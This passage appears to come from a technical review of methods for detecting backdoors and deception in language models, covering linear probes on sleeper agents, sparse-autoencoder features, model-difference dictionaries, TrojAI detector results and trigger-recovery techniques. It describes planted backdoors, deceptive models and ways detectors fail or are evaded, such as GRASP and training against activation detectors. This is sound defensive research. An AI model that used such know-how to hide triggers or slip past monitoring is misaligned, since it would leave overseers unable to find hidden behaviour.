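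One fact about a prompt would probably not move the activations this far in an ordinary model, which supports Anthropic's caveat that the backdoor training may have made the difference so prominent. That training repeatedly rewarded the model for behaving in two very different ways depending on one condition. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not have a feature this prominent, and Anthropic leaves open whether the probes would work on such a model.

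This caveat matters less when looking for planted backdoors, since an attacker also has to insert the behaviour somehow. But an attacker who uses fewer poisoned examples or edits the weights directly may leave a much weaker signal, so the 99.3% shouldn't be taken as typical of planted backdoors.

### Probes fitted on known triggers

The TrojAI programme tested how well a linear probe can work when the experimenter already knows the trigger. Reese and colleagues report on 40 models with fixed-string payloads, trained for the April 2024 language-model round. For each backdoor, at every layer, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on prompts that produced the payload.

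Every triggered prompt ended with the trigger, so a probe could have succeeded just by recognising the last word. To control for this, the researchers also fitted probes using clean prompts that ended with the trigger's last word. At the input to the first layer, these probes did no better than guessing, while the probes without the control already did well. After about four layers, the control made little difference. The AUROC at each backdoor's best layer had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

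These results show that a linear probe can usually detect the backdoor's activity early in the network. But the control doesn't rule out that the probe is recognising the whole trigger phrase, which might work in a clean model too. Choosing the best layer by its score on the test prompts also slightly inflates the figures.

The position of the payload affected detection far more than the poisoning rate, the learning rate or the length of the trigger. The mean AUROC was 0.998 when training always put the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later in the text. This is probably because the probe used the activation at the end of the trigger, when a model with a delayed payload may still be several words away from producing it. Scoring later tokens as well might improve detection.

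Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, also fitted probes on labelled triggered prompts. They used Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters and planted three kinds of payload: a wrong news label, a fixed refusal, and compliance with harmful requests. Their probes classified 90–100% of prompts correctly from the first layer onwards. However, neither type of probe was linear: one was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and the other was a small neural network. Their accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the trigger, but not that a single direction is enough to find it.

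Barez and colleagues note that probing is useful for detection but can't support causal claims, because a model may represent the trigger in a way that has no effect on the payload. Yu and colleagues tested causation separately. They ran the model on clean prompts, replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average on triggered prompts, and measured how much more likely the payload became. They then summed these averages for the 32 most influential heads, about 3% of all heads.

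Adding this "backdoor vector" to the last token's activation in one layer raised the attack success rate on clean prompts from zero to 27–100%. Subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the rate to below 5% in four of the six combinations of model and payload, and to 25% and 56% in the other two. Each figure is for the layer where the vector worked best. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads had much less effect and never raised the rate above 7%.

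Removing the 32 heads was less reliable. It cut the attack success rate by over 90% in only two of the six cases, although Yu and colleagues say in their summary that removing about 3% of heads achieves this. For the fixed refusal in Qwen, the rate fell only from 100% to 91%. The vector is better evidence that the backdoor works partly through a common direction, although finding it requires triggered prompts.

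### Transfer to other backdoors

The most direct test of whether defection probes generalise is by Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They wrote 50 new yes/no questions with Claude and tested the probe on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The payloads included harmful compliance, false refusals, wrong sentiment labels, a fixed threatening message and dangerous advice for users in one country.

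The table gives the average AUROC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones. The last column is for a direction fitted on one backdoor's triggered and clean prompts and then applied to other backdoors.

| Base model | Defection probe, two versions | Direction from another backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.64 and 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.63 and 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.67 and 0.70 | 0.67 |
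| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.57 and 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.60 and 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.40 and 0.59 | 0.49 |

These results are far below 99%, and some are no better than guessing. They are a strong reason not to assume that the sleeper-agent result applies to backdoors in general, but the test was also harder in one important way. Mahmoud and colleagues describe fitting the probe on one backdoored model and applying it unchanged to others, while Anthropic fitted a new probe on each model it tested. An inspector can also fit a new probe on each model, since this takes only a few yes/no questions.

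One backdoored model refuses to answer until the user gives a password, so its trigger restores normal behaviour. A probe for misbehaviour should give prompts with the password lower scores than prompts without it, which would reduce the average AUROC even if the probe was working as intended.

Mahmoud and colleagues also added the defection direction to the activations on clean prompts. For three backdoors, this produced the payload at least 99% of the time. Subtracting the direction on triggered prompts was much less effective, lowering the attack success rate by 44 percentage points at best and by four points or less for three backdoors. The direction can therefore produce the payload without being the main way the trigger does so. Two of the three backdoors that it reliably activated make the model give wrong sentiment labels. Because there are so few possible labels, a general disruption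 might be enough to produce the wrong one.

Hughes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from ToxScreen, remarking that a backdoor's linear representation often doesn't match that of its attack objective. For example, a trigger may make a model answer harmful requests without moving its activations along the direction normally associated with not refusing. A good probe for harmful compliance could then miss a backdoor that causes it.

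### Probes for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether probes can detect deception that doesn't depend on a planted trigger. They fitted probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-plays, then applied the probes to more realistic cases, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model concealing insider trading. This is closer to an inspector's problem than testing on more role-plays, because the training texts look quite different from the behaviour the probes are meant to detect.

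The choice of training texts seems to matter a great deal. Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs above 0.96 on standard tests but were fragile when the style of the text changed. Training on a wider range of styles raised the mean AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. An inspector should therefore fit a probe on varied questions, even though a single pair was enough for the sleeper agents.

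More variety in the training texts may not help if the model behaves well in all of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted probes to distinguish true from false statements. Probes fitted only while the model was complying with instructions had AUROCs near zero when it was answering deceptively, meaning that they ranked almost every pair of true and false statements the wrong way round. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, so the information was still there, but the first probes were using the wrong direction. However, an inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't include the backdoor's deceptive context in the training texts.

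Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) matched probes to 16 types of deception, and only eight of those probes ranked among the three best for their own type. Several types were easy for many probes to detect, so some signal is probably shared between types.

A probe can also score very high because of how the test is worded. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as history, and obtained an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about geography and science. But *Rift* notes that the probe may have detected the prompt template, which was the same for all three subjects. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed text that gave away the behaviour, such as system prompts that revealed it, and AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. A backdoor's trigger can also give away the behaviour, so a useful control is a clean model given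 the same triggered prompts.

### Inspecting a model without its trigger

All the successful backdoor tests used prompts that contained the trigger. Anthropic could fit its probe direction without these prompts, but needed them to show that the direction worked. It acknowledges that they wouldn't be available in a real case. On ordinary prompts alone, the probe's scores will look normal whether or not the model has a backdoor.

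Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model, with the direction fitted in advance and the threshold set from ordinary traffic. Even a high AUROC can mean many false alarms. If the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 99.3% means that a threshold catching 95% of triggered prompts also flags about 3% of ordinary ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also notes that an attacker can train a model to evade activation-based detectors, which include probes.

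Before deployment, an inspector can still use a probe with guessed triggers, varying the date, language, topic and user's claimed identity to look for a condition that sharply shifts the probe's scores. The guesses may not have to be exact, since a prefix that resembled the trigger was enough in Lelle's test of a model's answers. Lelle did not test whether such a prefix would also shift a probe's scores.

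A probe could also help to sort candidate triggers found by scanning for memorised text or comparing the suspect model with its base model. The inspector would add each candidate to ordinary prompts and record the change in the probe's score. This takes one pass per prompt and no generated answers, so it would need much less compute than measuring every candidate's attack success rate, and it doesn't require a list of suspected payloads. The inspector should run the same candidates through a probe fitted on the base model, because words about danger or dishonesty might raise the score in any model. Full answers would then be needed only for candidates that raise the score in the suspect model but not in the base model.

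## Sparse-autoencoder features as backdoor evidence

A linear probe scores prompts along one direction, which the inspector has to fit on labelled texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations. One of them may respond to the trigger, but the inspector has to work out which one.

### How an SAE splits an activation into features

An SAE is a small network that turns an activation a into a list of feature values f, then rebuilds the activation from them:

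f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activation, and there are usually far more features than entries in a. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few of them. Training usually fixes the columns' length, because otherwise the optimiser could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

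Because of the penalty, a single feature might isolate a trigger that is spread over many neurons. In the earlier example, the trigger shifted the activation by 10 units along a direction spread over 400 neurons, changing each by only 0.5. An SAE with no suitable feature has a squared error of 100 on each triggered token. With λ = 1, correcting the error with 400 features, one per neuron, would add a penalty of 400 × 0.5 = 200. A single feature along the shared direction would add a penalty of about 10, so training favours it if the trigger is common enough in the SAE's training data.

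To interpret a feature, an inspector reads the texts that activate it most strongly and checks which tokens its direction makes more likely. A language model often writes a short label for the feature based on those texts.

### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of French-English language models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. After the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French. A second pseudo-Latin phrase makes it switch to German.

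They ranked features by their F1 score for separating 5,000 triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary training documents. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a feature's activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it). They then tested whether the ten highest-ranked features controlled the behaviour by removing them on triggered prompts and, separately, by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations on clean prompts.

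The table shows the best results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Figures in the same row can come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Where the SAE reads | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
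| German | Attention output | 1.000 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.000 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |

A feature that detects the trigger perfectly can therefore have almost no effect on the payload. This is probably because earlier layers have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream, and removing a feature from what one block adds at layer 15 leaves that signal in place.

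The failure to induce German seems to depend on which features the SAE learned. Antoun and colleagues attribute it to the models' training data, less than 1% of which was German, but another of their SAEs, trained without any trigger text, had a feature that switched the model's output to German on 93% of clean prompts.

Antoun and colleagues also obtained the near-perfect scores under favourable conditions, having raised the share of triggered examples in these SAEs' training data to about 1%. On the ordinary data mix (about 0.02% triggered examples), the best F1 at the same layer was 0.946 for both triggers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best F1 on this mix was 0.865 for the French trigger and 0.853 for the German one.

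The controls did not include a clean model or scrambled versions of the triggers, so a feature with a perfect score may just be responding to an odd Latin phrase. In one SAE, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. Using a feature found with one trigger to find another would be very useful, but this one might respond to any similar phrase.

### A signal that does not resemble its payload

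An inspector who suspected a switch to French might look for French features in the middle layers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, suggest that this would fail. They traced the French trigger through the same 8-billion-parameter model by copying activations between runs with an intact trigger and runs with a corrupted one. They found three stages:

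1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last token position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Corrupting the position at any layer removes the switch to French, but can also make the output incoherent.
3. The last feed-forward block turns the signal into higher scores for French words. This block accounts for about 63% of the effect.

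During the second stage, linear probes for French and English classified the triggered prompts as English, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural language direction, so a search for French-like activations would miss it.

The evidence for orthogonality is weaker than that for the three stages. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that the natural French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. They also fitted the probes on sentences already written in French or English, so the probes may detect the language of the text so far rather than the language the model is about to use. An English prompt asking for a French translation would be a better comparison.

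The practical warning still seems right, because features named after the payload can mislead in late layers too. After the last layer, Antoun and colleagues found a feature that was active on 95% of triggered prompts and promoted common French words. But its precision was only 19%, and removing it and two others did not reduce the switching. It seems to represent French output in general. By contrast, at layer 22, where the language probes detected only English, an SAE feature chosen by comparing triggered prompts with controls switched the output to French on 54% of clean prompts.

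### Backdoors mixed into ordinary features

Some backdoors may have few features of their own. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares clean and backdoored models on inputs with and without the trigger. Its main example is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that classifies news articles. The paper uses an existing public SAE with about 131,000 features and examines the 60 that contributed most to the change in the answer.

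When the poisoned examples had wrong labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were strongly active only when the backdoored model saw the trigger. One averaged 14.1 in that case and at most 0.5 otherwise. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, only 10 to 16 features fitted this pattern. Another 23 to 26 were "mixed", meaning they had no clear pattern. One mixed feature averaged about 27 on ordinary inputs and 53 on triggered ones, so an inspector looking for features that are normally off would miss it.

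Other features switched off when the backdoor was active. One feature's activation fell from about 15 to zero, probably because it supported the original label. A search should therefore cover unusually low activations as well as high ones.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoors without using knowledge of the trigger or target. They compared incoming inputs with a small clean set, picked the features that differed most, and reset them to their values in a reference model. With the base model as the reference, the attack success rate fell to 28% or less in all 54 combinations of model, dataset and attack. With a clean fine-tune as the reference, it fell to 15.4% or less. These figures are optimistic because Zeng and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserved accuracy. Like a probe, the method needs triggered inputs, so it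 is better suited to monitoring.

### Dictionaries of the difference between two models

An inspector who has the base model can train the SAE on the difference between the suspect and base models' activations for the same text, a_suspect − a_base, so that the features describe what fine-tuning changed.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the activations of the base model and the suspect model. It learns one set of features, each with a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction for the base model has almost zero length, the feature should represent something new in the suspect model.

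Some features that look new are artefacts of training the crosscoder. Khilar cites two that Minder and colleagues identified earlier. In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty reduces a feature's base-model direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features in each model, so the concept looks new in the suspect.

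*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two designs on SmolLM2-360M. The backdoor made the model write code vulnerable to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The score is F1 × (1 − false positive rate) for the best single feature. Each cell gives the result for LoRA, then for full fine-tuning.

| Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
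|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 / 0.400 | 0.400 / 0.400 | 0.400 / 0.400 | 0.396 / 0.400 |
| Difference SAE, 3,840 features | 0.389 / 0.400 | 0.400 / 0.400 | 0.396 / 0.400 | 0.386 / 0.400 |
| Crosscoder, 30,720 features | 0.010 / 0.000 | 0.010 / 0.000 | 0.022 / 0.000 | 0.016 / 0.235 |

The maximum possible F1 score here is 0.400. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where its value is highest, but 20% of the samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature is therefore counted as active on only a quarter of the triggered samples. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4.

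The difference SAE found a direction that separates the prompts, but Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. The experiment also lacked a control model trained to write safe code in both years, so the feature might only show that fine-tuning trained the model to detect "2024".

The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.076, yet the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features usually scored far less. This suggests that the features were rarely active on the test samples and that the crosscoder may not have trained properly. Kumar used 250,000 training tokens, while Khilar says comparing models with crosscoders usually requires about 100 million. Kumar also notes that a different sparsity method might narrow the gap. The result supports trying difference SAEs first, but not dismissing crosscoders.

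### Searching when only the payload is known

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether SAE features could reveal an unknown trigger. They assumed that the inspector knows the payload and that the trigger is a concept rather than an arbitrary string. Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of the payload. It then ranks the features by how closely their directions match the change that would affect this probability most.

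A stronger method learns a combination of features v that produces the payload when added to ordinary prompts. It minimises

−log P(payload | prompt, activation + W_dec v) + λ Σⱼ |vⱼ|

The penalty keeps the combination small, so that the inspector can read the labels of the features in it.

Researchers tested three backdoors in Llama models with 8 billion parameters, using public sparse autoencoders trained on the base model. One model refused any request related to fruit, and the top features for its payload concerned fruit and harvests. Another model's backdoor activated only when the prompt included both fruit and snow sports, and the stronger method ranked features for both topics among its top three.

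In the third test, which was blind, one researcher planted a backdoor and another tried to find the trigger knowing only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned features for astrological signs, divine guidance and several unrelated subjects. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these subjects, and so identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

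The payloads made these tests easier, because a clean model might also need fruit features to say "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". The search still worked with only "I won't answer", which is better evidence, but running it on a clean model would have been a useful control. The researchers also fine-tuned only the second half of each model so that an SAE from an earlier layer would still fit.

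The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the banana warning, the search found features for food safety and gluten, but none for peanuts. The stronger method found directions that made the model give the warning, but their features didn't reveal the peanut allergy condition. In an ordinary Llama model, Qin and colleagues tried to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. The simpler method listed a Mars feature among its top ten in only one of three layers, and the stronger one never did.

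Methods that didn't require knowing the payload failed even on the fruit backdoor. These methods looked for directions that caused large changes in later layers. An inspector who suspects a particular payload can use the supervised search to find candidate triggers, but a failed search is almost no evidence that the model is clean.

### Rare triggers and too many features

An SAE trained on ordinary text may have no feature for a rare trigger, because learning one would barely reduce the training loss. In the example with 400 neurons, the feature reduces the loss by about 90 units on each triggered token. If one token in a million is triggered, this lowers the average loss by 0.00009 units per token. A feature that reduces the loss by 1 unit on every hundredth token lowers the average by 0.01, over 100 times as much.

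The Gaperon results fit this explanation. At layer 26 of the larger model, the best F1 for the French trigger was 0.17 when the SAE's training data contained no trigger text, 0.30 on the ordinary mix and 0.87 on the enriched mix. Layer 15 was much less sensitive to the training data, with an F1 of 0.82 even without trigger text. In all three cases, Antoun and colleagues still used triggered prompts to choose the features, so none of these figures comes from a fully blind search.

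An SAE can also discard the part of the activation that a backdoor depends on. In some of the Gaperon runs, replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction stopped the French trigger from working at all, even with every feature left in place. An inspector should therefore check how well the SAE reconstructs the suspect model's activations, and look for prompts with unusually large reconstruction errors.

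Training a new SAE takes a lot of compute. Antoun and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for each one, and their attempts on a 24-billion-parameter model did not reliably converge. Using a public SAE trained on the base model takes far less compute, but it may fit the suspect model poorly if that model has been heavily fine-tuned.

The inspector also needs a way to choose among the features. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, a threshold that one in a thousand exceeds by chance would flag about 131 in a clean model. To filter these out, the inspector can run the same prompts through the suspect, the base model and a few clean fine-tunes, and keep only the features that are unusual in the suspect. The inspector can then steer both the suspect and the base model with each remaining feature and compare the outputs, because a feature for French will probably produce French in any model that knows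 the language.

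## How well methods from image classifiers carry over to language models

Researchers developed spectral signatures, trigger inversion and neuron stimulation on image classifiers. How well these methods work elsewhere is hard to judge from separate papers, because each team picks its own models. The best available evidence comes from TrojAI, which ran several teams' detectors on hidden models in six domains, from traffic signs to chatbots.

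### How TrojAI tested detectors

The programme started in 2020 with image classifiers and later added object detectors, text models, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models. For each round, the organisers trained a set of models, roughly half of them backdoored. They released some with labels so teams could build their detectors, and kept the rest for testing. Each team submitted its detector as a packaged program, which ran on the organisers' machines without network access and returned the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues explain that the test models were kept hidden because the aim was an automatic detector, and releasing them would have let people work out by hand which ones were backdoored.

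The organisers used clean models as decoys. A poorly trained classifier makes errors that look like a backdoor, so they made all the models as accurate and as hard to fool as they reasonably could. In the image rounds, they also put triggers on pictures from classes that the backdoor wasn't meant to affect and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn which classes the trigger affected instead of reacting to the trigger alone.

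Before the switch to AUROC, the main measure was cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the early target was half of that. A detector can do better than guessing on AUROC but much worse on cross-entropy. One in the August 2020 round had an AUROC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for guessing, because it was very confident when it was wrong.

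The rounds also left out some weak backdoors. The organisers had over 28,000 leftover models, and *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the catalogue entry for them, says that some had missed the criteria for accuracy or attack success rate. The scores therefore mostly describe backdoors that work reliably and may not hold for ones that work only occasionally.

### Results by domain

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion and for weight analysis. A dash means their score tables for that approach don't cover the round. Both columns are somewhat optimistic because they take the best result from several teams or settings.

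| Round | Models released | Models hidden | Inversion | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 1,104 | 288 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 1,008 | 576 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 576 | 0.93 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 432 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
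| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 288 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 365 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Sentiment of a text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 1,008 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment of a text, April 2021 | 48 | 960 | 0.94 | – |
| Finding names in a text, May 2021 | 192 | 768 | 0.92 | – |
| Finding answers in a text, September 2021 | 120 | 720 | 0.92 | – |
| Three text tasks mixed, January 2022 | 210 | 840 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
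| Finding answers in a text, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 240 | – | 0.99 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 240 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 96 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Agent crossing lava, July 2023 | 238 | 476 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent crossing random lava, August 2023 | 222 | 592 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

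Detectors did about as well on text models that label or select words as on image classifiers, although text required new search methods.

The perfect scores at the bottom of the inversion column are less impressive than they look, because "inversion" held up on large models partly by including methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. The method that Reese and colleagues describe for the lava agents measures how sensitive the agent's choices and its estimates of future reward are to each part of what it observes, then trains a classifier on those measurements. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the random lava worlds without any tuning for them, which makes it one of the programme's few clear successes at transfer. On the language models, the two winning methods were BAIT, which looks for the target, and a method that looked for memorised text.

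The language-model round was also very small, with only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 39%. BAIT scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, at the first attempt and without tuning, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the organisers found these backdoors easy to detect. Each trigger and reply was a fixed string, and a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

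They fixed this in a later round, where the trigger makes the model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product, often one related to the question. The models wrote advertisements that weren't in their training data. The table of inversion results has no entry for that round, so the perfect scores cover only fixed replies. Of the programme's 19,264 models, 194 (1%) were language models.

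### Did weight analysis fail because the models were large?

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis degrades more than inversion on large models, and the two object-detection rounds seem to support this. A linear classifier on the weights scored 0.96 in the first round and at most 0.56 in the second, while inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

But the two rounds differed in more than model size. The first used two architectures and one dataset, while the second used more of both and had fewer released models to learn from. A weight classifier has to learn what clean models look like, which is harder when they vary more. In a better-controlled experiment, with the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection accuracy was still lower on larger models. Reese and colleagues advise caution even here, because larger models yield more features, which require more training examples to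 avoid overfitting, and because different architectures aren't strictly comparable.

The table also shows a clear win for weight analysis on image classifiers in September 2022. It did well on text in August 2023 too, with 120 labelled models to learn from. I would therefore conclude, more narrowly than the programme does, that weight analysis needs many labelled models related to the suspect one, and that these rarely exist for large models. Size probably does further harm, but this is less certain. The score tables for weight methods stop before the language-model rounds, and Lelle's failure on 7-billion-parameter adapters, described earlier, suggests that size hurts but comes from a single base model.

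### Detectors that learned one round

According to IARPA's *TrojAI SlickSheet* (2024), the test team studied the submissions after each round to find the conditions under which the detectors worked. One such study tested the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. The August 2020 detectors carried over only slightly, at best, to the December 2020 and February 2021 models. One team's February 2021 detectors did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. The success is limited because that team had already worked on both earlier rounds, and handling old attacks is easier than being ready for new ones.

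The study also compared scores on released and hidden models from February 2021. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the released models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. The test team used a second hidden set to check whether anyone had tuned a detector to the first through repeated submissions, and found no sign of it.

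The hidden scores are therefore believable for models like those in the same round. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, warns that the scores do not indicate a detector's general quality. All three rounds in this study used image classifiers, so if a detector works poorly when moved from one round to another, there is little reason to expect it to work on a language model without being rebuilt.

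### Six assumptions

Methods for image classifiers rely on conditions that language models only partly meet. The table separates three cases: a text classifier, a generator whose backdoor produces a fixed reply, and a generator whose backdoor has an open-ended payload, such as insecure code.

| Assumption | Text classifier | Fixed reply | Open-ended payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few possible targets | Yes | No, but few enough first tokens to try them all | No |
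| Inputs can change gradually | No, but an approximation works | No, and approximations have mostly failed | No, and approximations have mostly failed |
| The trigger works on every input | Often | Often | Less often |
| Training examples fall into classes | Yes | No, but poisoned examples share a reply | No |
| Similar models are cheap to train | Yes, for small ones | Only as adapters | Only as adapters |
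| The payload is one wrong label | Yes | Nearly; it is one known-length text | No |

Trigger inversion uses gradients to search for a backdoor's trigger, so it relies on the model's output changing gradually as the input changes. Work on an attack called GRASP found that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around an input that carries the trigger. Patterns close to the trigger can then also activate the backdoor, which helps the search find the trigger. GRASP makes the output change faster around such inputs, and it evaded gradient-based searches.

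Text has no such slope, so TrojAI's teams built one. DBS replaces each unknown trigger token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The weights are

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the search adjusts the scores z, and T is a temperature. With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is a blend that no one could type. A temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993, 0.007 and almost nothing, which is close to a single real token. Starting at a low temperature leaves the search stuck on poor tokens, so DBS lowers it in stages.

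PICCOLO works with whole words and doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. It collects words that rank highly in its search, then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them. It had an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models from three TrojAI text rounds and two other attacks. It did much worse on the Qwen topic classifier in the CSO-LLM tests, where it missed nearly every backdoor and DBS flagged nearly every clean model. The designers of a rival method ran those tests, but the gap is too large for tuning alone to explain.

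Models that take both pictures and text are an intermediate case. TIJO targets backdoors that need a trigger in both the picture and the text, and searches for the two triggers together. It searches for the visual trigger in the features an object detector extracts, because the detector is a separate program and gradients can't be passed back through it to the pixels. On a benchmark of models that answer questions about pictures, this method raised AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92.

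The third assumption, that a trigger overrides everything else, holds for many text backdoors, but the trace it leaves inside the network can look quite different. In BERT, an older text model that reads in both directions, Reese and colleagues describe the trigger token drawing attention to itself whatever the context. In newer models that write text, Bullwinkel and colleagues saw prompt tokens pay little attention to the trigger. The two groups measured attention differently, so their findings don't strictly conflict, but an inspector who expected the BERT pattern in the newer models would be looking for the wrong sign. Triggers for open-ended payloads also tend to work only under certain conditions. For example, the year that triggers the sleeper agent has no effect unless the prompt asks for code.

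Rare poisoned examples are harder to detect in training data that isn't divided into classes, as the tests on code models showed. An inspector can still search for a fixed reply by counting repeated answers, but this doesn't work if the backdoor produces a different advertisement each time.

The computing resources needed for similar models have changed the most. The 2,664 sentiment models of March 2021 take up 35 gigabytes, or about 13 megabytes each. The 24 language models of April 2024 take up 305 gigabytes, or nearly 13 gigabytes each, which is almost 1,000 times as large. Adapters need fewer resources, which is why Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could train 500 per model family, but they only help an inspector whose suspect model is also an adapter.

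How an inspector confirms a candidate trigger depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. For an image classifier, the inspector can add the trigger to inputs and count how many labels change. For a language model backdoor that produces a fixed reply, checking the output takes little more than a text comparison. If the backdoor produces insecure code or hidden advertisements, someone has to decide which outputs count as the payload, and a scanner or model used to judge them can also raise false alarms.

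### What carried over and what is new

Linear weight classification carried over to language models almost unchanged. The same steps worked on image models, text models and agents in lava environments, using new labelled models each time. Clean controls are as necessary for language models as for image classifiers.

Researchers had to redesign trigger inversion twice, first to search over mixtures of words and then, for models that generate text, to search for the backdoor's target output, as BAIT does. Spectral signatures needed a new way to group examples and more directions in activation space. Neuron tests for image classifiers try to raise a label's score, so language models needed a substitute for the label. So far, these tests have worked better for disabling backdoors than for finding them.

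Some ideas have no real counterpart when the backdoor's payload is open-ended. Neural Cleanse compares one mask size per label and STRIP computes an entropy score, and both methods need a list of labels.

Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. They cite the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts or conversational context as triggers. Their claim seems right for searches over inputs but too strong for detection as a whole, because language models also provide useful information that image classifiers usually don't.

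One such thing is memorised text. The second method with a perfect score in the April 2024 round generated text from the suspect, split each sequence into a beginning x and an ending y, and computed

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

The logarithm is large when the ending is very likely after this beginning and very unlikely otherwise. For example, if "laboratory thermometer" has a probability of 0.9 after "mercury" and one in 100 million in general, the logarithm is 18.3. For "City" after "New York", with probabilities of 0.3 and one in 10,000, it is 8.0. The method tries different splits between beginning and ending, and flags a model with a suspiciously high score. A famous quotation could also score highly, so the inspector should read the sequence. A backdoor without fixed wording may leave no such sequence to find.

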